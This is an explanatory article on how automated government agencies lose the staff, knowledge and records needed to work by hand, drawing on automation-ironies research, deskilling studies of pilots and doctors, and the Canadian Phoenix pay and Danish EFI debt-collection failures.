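# Loss of Manual Fallback Capacity in Automated Government Agencies

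## What a manual fallback consists of and how it is lost

Government agencies use software to calculate pensions, pay staff, assess taxes, collect debts and decide applications for benefits. Clerks once did this work with files, forms and rule books, and some still do part of it. Manual fallback capacity is an agency's ability to keep this work going, at some stated volume, when its automated system is unavailable or wrong. The volume matters because a fallback that covers 50 claims a day is of little use to an office that receives 5,000.

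An agency can lose its manual fallback without deciding to. Cutting staff, discontinuing paper forms or closing counters saves money and does no visible harm while the software works. The loss becomes apparent when the system stops or someone asks whether its decisions were right.

A manual fallback has two parts: operating capacity, which lets staff do the work themselves, and checking capacity, which lets them tell whether the system's output is right and correct it if it is wrong.

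### A claim decided by hand

Students with disabilities in Denmark can apply for a supplementary study grant. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the official guideline for this grant as a test case for turning law into software. A passage on page 14 of the 21-page guideline covers incomplete applications. The caseworker, the official who gathers the facts on a claim and decides it or prepares the decision, may ask the student for more information and must then set a deadline. The student may ask for more time. If the student neither asks for more time nor sends anything, the agency decides based on the information it has and often rejects the application.

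Operating capacity here is a caseworker's ability to find the file, write the letter, set the date, weigh the medical evidence and start a payment. Checking capacity is the ability to notice, when reviewing a software-generated rejection, that the student's request for an extension went unanswered. An office may have one without the other. A supervisor with thirty years' experience may spot a wrong rejection at once but have no means of paying the student outside the system. A temporary clerk with a stack of forms may be able to process simple claims but not know whether a computed amount is correct.

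Checking also depends on what the software shows. Chalkidis and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to hold a caseworker accountable for a chatbot's answer unless the caseworker also sees valid legal reasoning for it. They propose using a language model only for the conversation with the citizen and leaving the conclusion to an explicit model of the rules that a legal expert can read. This would help officials check decisions. But the project also aims for its rule models first to support and ultimately to replace the current electronic guidelines and forms. If that happens, the working version of the rules will be inside the kind of system that a manual fallback has to work without.

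A fallback for the grant needs six things, and an agency can lose each of them in its own way.

| What the fallback needs | In the grant claim | How an agency loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Enough trained people | Caseworkers free to take claims that software normally handles | Layoffs, retirements without replacement, closed local offices |
| Knowledge of the rules | Knowing that a request for medical information needs a deadline | Lack of practice; recruits who learn the screens and never the rules |
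| Reachable records | The student's file, medical evidence and earlier decisions | Deletion of paper files; a single electronic copy inside the failed system |
| Forms and tools | An application form, letter templates, a way to calculate and pay | Withdrawal of paper forms; payment files that only the system can produce |
| Legal authority | An official with the power to decide and sign without the system | New procedures that recognise only decisions made in the system |
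| Time | The days left before the student's rent falls due | Staffing levels and deadlines that assume the software's speed |

The scarcest component of a manual fallback limits how many cases an agency can process by hand. Fifty experienced caseworkers cannot decide claims that depend on files they cannot open, however well they know the law. An agency can reprint a form within days, but training someone to know the exceptions takes far longer, and a record that existed only in the failed system may never be recovered. Staff are the easiest component to cut early, particularly where savings from layoffs helped to justify buying the software. The usual protection against cutting them before anyone knows whether the software works is parallel running, in which an agency processes the same cases with the old and new systems and compares the results.

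### A worked example: five days without the system

A hypothetical agency receives 10,000 claims a day. Software settles 95% of them and passes the other 500 to 50 staff, who each finish ten a day. When the system fails, the same staff can still finish only 500 claims a day by hand, so throughput, the number of cases completed in a given time, falls by 95%.

The backlog after an outage is the number of days multiplied by the gap between arrivals and manual throughput:

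5 × (10,000 − 500) = 47,500 claims

Once the system is running again it has to deal with each day's new claims as well as the old ones. If the agency has spare capacity for 1,000 extra claims a day, recovery takes

47,500 ÷ 1,000 = 47.5 days

Each day of outage therefore adds nine and a half days of recovery. Doubling the caseworkers to 100 barely changes this, since the backlog still reaches 45,000 claims and takes 45 days to clear. Doubling the spare capacity of the restored system cuts recovery to just under 24 days, and ending the outage a day sooner cuts it to 38. The agency would need 1,000 caseworkers to match the software by hand, and an agency that has automated 95% of its claims is unlikely to keep that many.

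A small manual team is still worth having because it can choose which claims to take. If 400 of each day's claims come from people with no other income, a team that makes 500 decisions a day can cover all of them, provided staff can identify them without the system. After the outage, waiting times depend on the order of work. If the agency processes claims strictly by date of arrival, nobody waits more than about five days, but everyone who applies in the following weeks waits a little. If it processes each day's new claims first, the last claimant in the backlog waits almost seven weeks.

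The arithmetic leaves out phone calls from people whose claims have stopped. The staff who answer these calls are often the same staff who would decide the claims. Chalkidis and colleagues note that during the Covid-19 pandemic, many Danes were unsure how to interpret the official guideline on close contacts and called a help line, sometimes waiting for hours.

Suppose instead that the same software keeps running but gets 1% of its decisions wrong, which is 95 claims a day. No queue forms. If staff re-decide a random 100 automated claims each day, they have about a 63% chance of finding at least one error, assuming the caseworker who meets a wrong decision recognises it. The work takes a fifth of their hours, so 100 of the difficult claims go undecided each day. If staff don't sample any claims, more than 23,000 errors accumulate within 250 working days.

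### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), explains why that recognition fades. The paper is about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, but its argument depends on little that is specific to either.

The designer of an automated system may regard the human operator as unreliable and inefficient, and want to remove as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, often with little thought given to supporting them. In a plant, these tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

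Taking over from an automated system takes skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Operators are also asked to take over when something has already gone wrong, and the job then requires more skill than usual.

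Knowledge also fades without use. People recall what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the results, so they retain little from classroom teaching without practice. Bainbridge observed that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An operator who takes over suddenly also lacks a picture of the current state of the process. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it.

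Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the agency or plant installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether a result looks acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". Her last irony is that the systems that most rarely need human intervention may need the greatest investment in training.

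In a claims office, the work left to people is the 500 claims a day that the software cannot settle. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work, and caseworkers who handle difficult claims every day likewise keep using the rules. But they lose practice at handling an ordinary claim from start to finish, and fewer people stay in practice as the automated share grows. Claims also seldom need an answer within seconds. Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they have time, and an official can re-decide last week's claims without hurry, so the real-time impossibility she described does not apply to a single claim. With 9,500 claims a day, however, the task becomes impossible again because there are not enough staff hours.

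As one remedy, she suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. An office could do something similar by having caseworkers decide a few ordinary claims unaided every week. She also suggested that automatic systems should fail obviously, and that where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. The paper is an argument based on other people's studies of industrial plants and pilots, so it does not measure how much skill is lost or how fast.

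### What tests of pilots and doctors found

Later measurements come mostly from aviation and medicine. They mainly concern skill decay, the loss of a learned ability through lack of practice, but also automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator and took away cockpit systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with computerised navigation. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and its guidance display off, yet the group's handling of the aircraft remained good. During arrival without either aid, the pilots strayed off course in one of 48 assignments and off altitude in five, compared with none and one on autopilot. These differences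 were not statistically significant. Speed control did worsen in the busy minutes after an abandoned landing.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that flying requires. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon, a method that all 16 had learned thoroughly and none still practised. Only one made no significant errors. Seven misidentified the point at which a pilot must give up the landing, six failed to fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Most could still tune the equipment, but they lost track of where they were in the procedure and what came next.

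The experimenters also gave each pilot a faulty altimeter and disabled the warnings that would normally announce the fault. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the reading with the other altimeters in the cockpit. Twelve, including all five who made no comparison, followed the bad reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Noticing the problem did not reliably lead pilots to correct it. Accepting a plain instrument's reading is a simple relative of automation bias. Pilots who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings during airline training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest this may be because the training covers a few familiar failures. An agency that rehearses the same outage every year may be no better prepared for unfamiliar ones.

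The sample was small, and nobody had tested these pilots before they came to rely on automation, so the experiment shows where they were weak but not how much they had lost. The results agree with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, in which trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills while their memory for procedures deteriorated. Casework consists almost entirely of the kind of skill that faded, such as recalling the steps, knowing how far a case has got, and noticing a figure that cannot be right. Because caseworkers can open the guideline or ask a colleague while the claim waits, the pilots' results are a poor guide to how many mistakes officials will make, though a fair guide to which skills they will lose.

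More recent evidence comes from doctors using AI rather than pilots using autopilot. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. After the software was introduced in late 2021, it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 1,443 examinations were performed by 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points)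 persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Budzyń and colleagues are cautious about what caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from the waiting list, and the number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods. The centres with the highest initial detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%, which a change in the patients could explain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

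A later Norwegian trial, however, found no significant fall in detection below the starting rate. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%, with no significant change at any step. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software and was 36.3% after its removal, which was not significantly above the starting rate after adjustment for differences between patients. Some of these seven did very few examinations in the last phase, and the confidence intervals are consistent with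 a modest loss or gain.

The two studies examined different situations, which may explain their different results. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the software, while the Polish doctors still used it on some days and worked without it on others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the software is permanently removed. A government office in an outage is closer to the Polish case. Its staff use the system every day, lose it without warning and expect it back within hours or days, so they would not benefit from a recovery that takes three months. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the drop among the Polish doctors to over-reliance, and cite an experiment with mammograms in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

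Both groups were doctors, not claims officials, and the comparison probably understates the risk to officials. An endoscopist using AI still performs every examination and looks at every screen, but in an office where software settles 95% of claims, nobody looks at those claims. That arrangement also lasts for years, while the Polish study covered three months. The less experienced Norwegian doctors are more like new recruits. The software improved their performance while it was on, but the trial found no lasting improvement without it. Those doctors had performed at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, whereas a caseworker who joins after the software arrives may never have decided an ordinary claim.

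## Canada's Phoenix pay system: staff cut before the software worked

The Canadian government lost much of its payroll fallback by eliminating the jobs of the people who had the skills, faster than it would have through disuse. In 2016 it replaced its 40-year-old pay system with software called Phoenix. By then it had moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies to a new office with fewer staff, many of them new to the job. Phoenix paid tens of thousands of employees late or in the wrong amount, and in March 2026 the office still had more than 130,000 overdue transactions.

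The main account of how this happened is *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), an audit by the Office of the Auditor General of Canada, which examines federal spending for Parliament.

### A plan that depended on fewer people

The old system paid about 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies roughly C$22 billion a year. In *The Phoenix Pay Problem* (2018), the Standing Senate Committee on National Finance counted more than 105 collective agreements and 80,000 pay rules. Payroll was in trouble well before Phoenix. In 2007, public servants complained of long delays, and the department in charge reported relying on outdated technology, extensive manual work and experts who would soon retire.

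In 2009 the department now called Public Services and Procurement Canada began two projects. One moved the pay work of 46 departments and agencies, which had employed their own specialists, to a single Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The other gave all 101 organisations new software, a commercial product that IBM would adapt to the government's rules. The budget was $310 million, half of it for the software, and the government expected to save about $70 million a year from 2016–17.

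Most of the savings were to come from cutting staff. The government eliminated about 1,200 positions for compensation advisors, the specialists who process pay. It created 550 positions at Miramichi, 460 of them for advisors, for a net cut of about 650 positions. The other 55 organisations kept their roughly 800 advisors.

The figure of 460 depended on an assumption about productivity. Before the change, an advisor handled the pay files of 184 employees on average. Public Services and Procurement Canada expected this to rise to 200 after centralisation and 400 once Phoenix was running. The 46 organisations had 184,000 employees, so the plan needed

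184,000 ÷ 400 = 460 advisors

By July 2015, seven months before the launch, the department knew that each Miramichi advisor could handle only about 150 files, fewer than before the move. At that rate the same employees needed

184,000 ÷ 150 ≈ 1,227 advisors

which is roughly the number of positions the government had eliminated. The Pay Centre then held 92,000 files and could handle about 69,000. The department neither hired more advisors nor revised the expected savings, and it went on to transfer the other 92,000 files.

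### What the advisors did that Phoenix could not

Compensation advisors processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. If a prison officer covers for an absent supervisor for three weeks, works nights, and then transfers to another department, someone has to find the supervisor's pay rate, work out the temporary increase, add the shift premiums, and stop the officer's pay in one department and start it in the other. If the paperwork arrives late, someone also has to calculate the back pay.

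At its launch, Phoenix could not process requests for retroactive pay or automatically calculate the pay increase for an "acting" appointment, the government's term for temporary work in a higher position. *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (Reza, 2026), the testimony and briefing notes of the department's deputy minister, lists overtime, shift work, acting pay and transfers among the problems that emerged as Phoenix came into use.

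Pay advisors could still do by hand what Phoenix could not, and the department responsible for the system was relying on them. In January 2016, its representatives told the heads of other departments that Phoenix had more than 100 unresolved defects but that manual solutions were in place. Those solutions depended on pay advisors, and the same project had just cut their numbers.

An official of the audit office told the Senate committee that few of the advisors who lost their jobs agreed to move to Miramichi, so the Pay Centre hired many people with little experience. Its employees told visiting senators that the Pay Centre had cut general compensation training from 18 months to 12, and that training in Phoenix itself lasted four days. They also said that files from the departments often arrived incomplete. Advisors in Miramichi had to request the missing information and wait, whereas an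 advisor working in the department could have asked a colleague down the hall.

Errors also became harder to correct the longer they waited. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), an audit of the plan to replace Phoenix, notes that late processing makes a transaction more complex and time-consuming. A missed acting increase may affect later overtime, deductions and tax slips. An error that an experienced advisor could have fixed before payday therefore needed several corrections if nobody reached it for months, which took time away from other employees' files. With too few trained staff, a software fault can create a backlog that remains after the fault is fixed.

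### Parallel running and staged cutover

Two methods limit the damage that a faulty new payroll system can do.

To run a payroll in parallel, staff enter the same new hires, leave and overtime in both systems for each pay period. Both systems calculate every employee's gross pay, deductions and net pay, but the agency pays only the amounts the old system calculates. Staff then trace every difference between the two results to its cause. The new software may apply a rule wrongly, the data transfer may have corrupted a record, or the old system may have been wrong. Programmers correct the fault, and staff compare the results again in the next period.

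The number of employees in a trial matters because small groups often miss rare faults. If a fault affects one employee in 5,000, a trial with 500 people has about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, and a trial with 10,000 has about an 86% chance. The mix of employees matters too, since a trial with only office workers on fixed hours will not reveal a fault in shift premiums.

How long a trial needs to run depends on how often the difficult cases occur. Under fortnightly pay, ten weeks of parallel running covers five pay periods, which is enough to test ordinary pay, overtime and some transfers. It may miss year-end tax slips and the large retroactive payments that follow a new collective agreement. To catch these, an agency can extend the trial to a full year or replay past pay periods through the new software.

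The agency also has to decide in advance what result would make it keep the old system or go back to it. For example, it might do so if more than 1% of employees show a difference of over $50 in two successive periods, or if staff cannot explain the differences before the next payday. Going back is easy during parallel running because the old system is still paying people. It soon becomes difficult after the cutover, when live work moves to the new system, because staff enter promotions, resignations and new bank details only there. Within three months, the old records lack six pay periods of changes.

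Checking the software mainly takes staff time. Suppose an advisor can explain ten differences a day. If 2% of employees have a difference each pay period, 10,000 employees would produce 200 cases, enough to occupy two advisors full-time. All 184,000 employees served by Miramichi would require about 37 advisors. However, the audit office estimated that 30% of employees had errors in their pay in April 2016, and explaining each of those errors separately would have taken more than 550 advisors. The true figure would be lower because many differences share a cause, but an agency that has already cut its staff to the level needed for working software has few people left to check whether the software works.

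Staged cutover moves work in parts, so a failure affects only the part already moved. It is cheaper, but it protects the remaining employees only if the agency waits long enough to see the first group's errors and is willing to stop. Phoenix went live in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in 67 more on 21 April. The original plan had put seven months between the two stages. The two-month gap left only about four paydays to discover faults and too little time to correct many of them.

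### What the department dropped before the launch

The cuts to the project began in 2012. IBM estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and implement, but the budget was $155 million. The three executives in charge did not consider asking for more money. Instead, they removed or deferred more than 100 important pay functions, which they planned to add after all 101 organisations had moved to Phoenix.

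| Safeguard | What the department did, according to the 2018 audit |
|---|---|
| Complete functions | Identified 984 functions as necessary for the launch. Of 111 that auditors reviewed, 30 were missing when Phoenix went live |
| Tests of each function | Tested the other 81, of which 20% failed, and did not retest the failures |
| Test of the whole system | Never tested Phoenix as a whole or completed the final testing by pay advisors |
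| Pilot | Cancelled a trial with one department in June 2015 |
| Gap between stages | Shortened it from seven months to two |
| Contingency plan | Finalised it less than two weeks before the launch and never tested it |

The pilot would have been the closest thing to a parallel run, because it would have tested a live version of Phoenix without affecting pay that the old system was still processing. The executives cancelled it because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects, and because rescheduling the pilot would have delayed the launch. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts' *Report 1, Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) quotes an IBM representative who said that the software, business processes and training were not ready for the pilot. The department launched Phoenix in 34 organisations eight months after the cancellation.

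The contingency plan mostly covered what to do if Phoenix stopped operating. It did not cover what happened, which was that Phoenix kept running but produced wrong results. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would continue to operate while staff resolved the problems, but the plan did not explain how they would do this or who would be responsible. The department sent the plan to other organisations less than a week before the launch and asked them to write their own.

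The executives had several warnings. Just before a briefing on 29 January 2016, 14 departments and agencies, including some of the largest, raised significant concerns about testing, training and the Pay Centre. On 11 February the consulting company Gartner, which the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had hired to assess readiness, advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system in parallel. The executives did not consider Gartner's findings before the launch. A week after Gartner's advice, they told their deputy minister that everything was ready.

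Besides the budget, the dismissal of pay advisors gave managers a reason to hurry. An IBM official told the Senate committee that government managers needed everything in place by April 2016 because the advisors had already received their notices. IBM had proposed launching in July and August 2016. The department said at the January briefing that it lacked the money and the advisors to keep the old system running if it delayed Phoenix.

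### The launch and the backlog

Problems began as soon as Phoenix went live. By June 2017, pay errors came to more than $520 million. The government owed $228 million to 51,000 underpaid people, and another 59,000 overpaid people owed it $295 million. A union leader told senators about an employee who returned from disability leave and got no pay for her first two months back, then irregular amounts, while the government repeatedly asked her to return overpayments.

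Outstanding transactions at the Pay Centre rose for almost two years after the launch. Counting methods changed over time, so the table shows the direction of the backlog more reliably than its exact size.

| Date | Transactions | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2016 | 95,589 | Pending requests, before Phoenix |
| 30 June 2017 | 494,534 | Outstanding requests, counted by the auditors |
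| 24 January 2018 | 633,000 | Pending requests, near the peak |
| 30 May 2018 | 596,000 | Outstanding requests |
| 30 April 2023 | 410,270 | Overdue transactions, counted by the auditors |
| 30 September 2025 | 233,653 | Overdue transactions, counted by the auditors |
| 25 March 2026 | 206,000 | All transactions ready to process, of which 132,000 were overdue by the department's count |

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada counted 233,653 overdue transactions in September 2025, affecting 133,619 employees. Two thirds of the transactions were more than a year old, and 7% were more than six years old. Six days earlier, the department's figures had shown 186,000 transactions past the service standard, its time limit for processing. The Office's total was higher because it included time and transactions that the department leaves out. The department doesn't count the time the Pay Centre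 spends waiting for documents from another department or verifying its own work, although the employee is still waiting.

A return to the old system might have limited the damage. Carla Qualtrough, the minister responsible in 2018, told the Senate committee that there had been no existing system to stay with, because "we didn't have people to run the system." An official of the audit office said that the old system kept operating until April 2016 for the departments in the second stage, and that a return might have been possible for a while, though the auditors had not checked. The software for a fallback therefore still existed for at least two months after the launch, but the trained people to run it were missing, and nobody could have hired and trained them in that time.

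### An expensive recovery

The department hired almost 1,000 new employees, more than the net number of positions the project had eliminated. The Senate committee estimated that the government faced about $2.2 billion in unplanned spending, more than 31 years' worth of the savings it had expected. The committee asked for annual reports on the total cost. According to the union PSAC's undated *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, the Treasury Board has since recommended ending public reporting of that cost.

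In May 2018 the senators calculated that clearing the backlog would take more than five years at the existing pace. Almost eight years later the backlog remains, though Reza reports that it has fallen by 412,000 transactions, or 65%, since its peak. The department aimed to have no transactions older than a year by March 2026, but it still had 92,000.

Ten years after Phoenix launched, Pay Centre staff still process most transactions by hand. According to the department's figures, they handled about 1.14 million transactions manually over the 12 reporting periods to 25 March 2026, or 77% of the total, while automation handled about 346,000. Phoenix does save time on simple cases, and some Pay Centre employees told the senators that it processed routine transactions four times faster. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) puts spending on current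 pay operations at about $786 million for 2025–26, including $318 million for the Pay Centre and its advisors.

Staff suggested a change that restored some of the knowledge of individual departments lost through centralisation. The Pay Centre had organised advisors by type of transaction. In a pilot, 25 advisors formed teams, or "pods", that served 10,000 employees in three organisations, so that each advisor came to know particular departments and their pay problems. The Pay Centre judged the pilot successful and planned to extend the teams to all 46 organisations by July 2019. Gartner had recommended the same staged approach, starting with a small group, for Phoenix. The pilot had one advisor for every 400 employees, which matches the original plan, but the Senate committee gives no error rates for the pilot.

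### Two departments with the same software

Two Canadian agencies also offer a rough comparison between keeping advisors and losing them. Statistics Canada was among the 55 organisations that kept their own. Its officials told the Senate committee that 20% of its 7,500 employees had experienced a payroll problem and that the number was falling. They cited the advisors' detailed knowledge of payroll in six regional offices as one reason. Correctional Service Canada, which runs the federal prisons, laid off all its compensation staff as the work moved to Miramichi. More than 12,000 of its 18,000 employees had an open file at the Pay Centre, and its officials said the situation was not improving.

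The two agencies also differ in how complicated their pay is. Prison officers work shifts and overtime and may receive isolation allowances, none of which Phoenix was programmed to support. Most statisticians have simpler pay, although Statistics Canada deals with five unions and 11 collective agreements. The figures also come from the agencies' own officials, who measured slightly different things. Advisors may have reduced the harm, but the comparison can't show by how much. They did not prevent every error, since one in five Statistics Canada employees still had a problem.

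### Bad management, complicated rules or missing staff

The 2018 audit called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight" and did not blame staff cuts as such. No one independent of the project could tell the deputy minister that the system was not ready, and the executives put budget and schedule ahead of whether people would be paid. A separate government-commissioned study by the consultants Goss Gilroy concluded that officials had underestimated the complexity of the whole change and should have simplified the pay rules first. On this view, Phoenix would have failed even if all 1,200 advisors had stayed.

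The staff cuts were only part of the problem. Phoenix could not process retroactive pay, regardless of how many people worked at the Pay Centre in Miramichi, and the backlog kept growing until January 2018 despite almost 1,000 new staff. Errors also start outside the Pay Centre. According to the 2026 audit, 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in 2024–25. About two thirds of the errors came from data entry and one third from delays in processing.

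But there is evidence that the staff cuts did separate harm. Pending requests at the Pay Centre more than doubled in the year to 31 January 2016, while the old software was still calculating everyone's pay. Productivity at Miramichi fell from 184 files per advisor to about 150 in the same period, and the Office of the Auditor General of Canada attributed the Pay Centre's shortfall largely to a lack of training and experience. The 2018 auditors did not examine the events that led to centralisation, so their conclusions about project management do not rule out the staff cuts as a cause.

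Complicated pay rules are a weak alternative explanation for Phoenix's failures. The old system paid people under similarly complicated rules, though with delays, because advisors handled the exceptions. Cutting the advisors before the software worked exposed how many of those rules it could not apply.

The staff cuts cannot be separated from bad management, because the promised savings came mainly from needing fewer advisors. The executives could not keep the old system, hold a longer trial or wait for IBM's proposed dates without paying for staff the budget had already removed. Defective software went live because of poor management, but the loss of advisors was much of the reason the government could not return to the old system and the errors took so long to clear. It is unclear how to divide the blame, since no audit has estimated how large the backlog would have been if the advisors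 had stayed.

### Dayforce, the replacement

The government is now replacing Phoenix and more than 30 human resources systems with Dayforce, a commercial product that the vendor hosts. The Government of Canada's *Human Capital Management Feasibility Report* concluded that the change was feasible, but that feasibility did not mean the government was ready. Of the report's five criteria, the government scored lowest on whether it could operate the system once live, including managing its data. The evidence for that criterion scored 74.9% for quality, which the report rates as insufficient.

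The government is introducing Dayforce much more cautiously than it introduced Phoenix in 2016. Three organisations will move first: the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer networks, and Public Services and Procurement Canada. Their move is planned for 2027 to 2028, according to Reza's briefing. The three employ about 30,000 of the 431,000 people on the payroll, according to the union PIPSC's *Government moves forward with Dayforce*, so the first stage covers about 7%. Larger groups will follow, and the government plans to run both systems until the last organisation has moved.

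The department is also comparing the two systems' results before anyone's pay depends on Dayforce. During the feasibility project, it ran pay for two of the three organisations through both systems. Another test cycle began on 21 November 2025, comparing gross and net pay for the same employees and pay periods. A larger, more complex cycle was scheduled for 20 April to 30 June 2026.

Phoenix is an awkward standard for these comparisons because its own payments are sometimes wrong. The government reports average fortnightly payroll accuracy of 98.8% in early 2026. If this means that 1.2% of employees receive a wrong amount each payday, and errors fall at random, about 27% of employees would have at least one error over 26 paydays, which is close to the 29% that the auditors found for 2024–25. At that rate, a test on 30,000 people would produce about 360 differences per payday even if Dayforce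 were perfect, and someone who knows the pay rules would have to decide which system is right in each case. If staff copied a wrong record from Phoenix into Dayforce, the two systems may agree and both be wrong.

Auditors warned in 2026 that any errors still uncorrected at the move to the new system, Dayforce, will carry over into it. The department has therefore concentrated on the organisations that move first. Between April and September 2025 it cut Shared Services Canada's backlog by 61% and its own by 44%, but the backlog of all other organisations by only 21%. The auditors found that it had not fully assessed whether this priority would leave later groups with more and older cases. Cuts to the public service may add to the work, because every departure creates new pay transactions.

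Simplifying the rules was one of the main lessons of Phoenix, but it has gone slowly. By September 2025 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had put one of four proposed simplifications to the unions and had no agreement on any. The department has instead asked the vendor for custom additions to handle the existing rules. The auditors counted three, costing almost $4 million a year, and Reza's briefing now puts the number at nine. Phoenix had hundreds of customisations.

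The schedule is the clearest parallel with 2016. In January 2026 the department brought forward the date for moving every organisation to Dayforce from 2034 to March 2031, partly to avoid the cost and complexity of running two systems for so long. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada identified the risk of having less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, clear the backlog, prepare data and train staff. It still concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate pay and value for money, with time to correct its course. That conclusion covers only planning, because the auditors did not examine the system's development or testing. They put the preliminary cost at $4.2 billion, excluding the departments' own costs of moving. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, called the estimate rough and expected the real figure to be higher, as Global News reported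 in *Progress on Phoenix pay system backlog is ‘limited,’ auditor general finds* (2026).

The shorter schedule has one advantage for a fallback, because it leaves more time before vendor support for Phoenix could end. That could happen as early as 2036, five years after the new completion date and two years after the original one. The government is keeping pay data in Phoenix until Dayforce is fully in place, but an organisation that had to go back would also need up-to-date records and advisors who still knew how to use Phoenix.

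## Denmark's public debt collection: rebuilding after a failed system

Denmark gave up on its failed debt collection system, whereas the Canadian government kept Phoenix running and hired people to correct its errors. In September 2015 the Danish tax authority, SKAT, stopped the software that collected debts owed to public bodies and returned to manual work. Staff numbers recovered within about two years, but the replacement software was still incomplete nine years later.

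### One authority, one system

Danish public debts include unpaid tax, parking fines and child support. State bodies and municipalities collected the debts owed to them until 2005, when the government gave the whole task to SKAT. The parliamentary ombudsman (Folketingets Ombudsmand, 2014) cites a 2005 bill that planned for one authority, one set of rules and one computer system by 2007. SKAT began developing the system in 2006 and called it EFI, a Danish abbreviation for "a joint collection system". After repeated delays and cost increases, SKAT launched the first part in September 2013.

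About 800 bodies outside SKAT send reminders to their debtors and then pass unpaid claims to SKAT, which tries to agree on a payment plan with the debtor. If that fails, SKAT can take a share of the debtor's wages, send a bailiff to seize property, report the debtor to a credit register or withhold a tax refund. The government wanted EFI to automate this work. Wage deductions suited automation because they cost far less than a bailiff's visit and software can start them.

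Public debts also expire. A claim normally lapses after three years unless SKAT postpones the date, for example by deducting from wages. Some claims, including fines, have a final limit that no step can extend. A debt claim may therefore no longer exist after years in a backlog, whereas an underpaid employee is still owed the money.

### Staff cuts before and after the launch

SKAT's resources fell sharply from the mid-2000s, partly because the government expected efficiency gains. The Ministry of Taxation (Skatteministeriet) acknowledged in its 2015 plan for ending the crisis, *SKAT ud af krisen*, that some of those gains never came. Between 2005 and 2013 SKAT hired very few people and saved money largely by not replacing experienced staff who left.

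In the 2012–13 session, Skatteministeriet told parliament's tax committee that auditors had criticised it because planned efficiencies in debt collection had not happened, and that the reason was the delay of the EFI software. In autumn 2013, soon after EFI's launch, SKAT dismissed 329 employees and another 100 left voluntarily, according to *SKATs forvaltning af restancer* (2014), an audit by Rigsrevisionen, the Danish national audit office. Of these 429 people, 105 worked in collection, so EFI cannot explain all the departures. But by January 2014 SKAT was lending collection 60 employees from other departments for three months. At various times it also moved 320 people within collection to manual tasks.

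SKAT had chosen to launch EFI in parts, so it knew that staff would have to do the missing steps by hand. Rigsrevisionen found that SKAT had no plan for how they would do this, how many people would be needed or for how long.

### Old records and unlawful collection

SKAT scaled down collection from April 2013 and closed it completely in August to move records from its older systems into EFI. The transfer covered 19.1 million claims against 600,000 debtors. SKAT had begun analysing the old records in 2009, but only to see whether they were complete and could be moved. It assumed that the data were correct and the claims legally valid.

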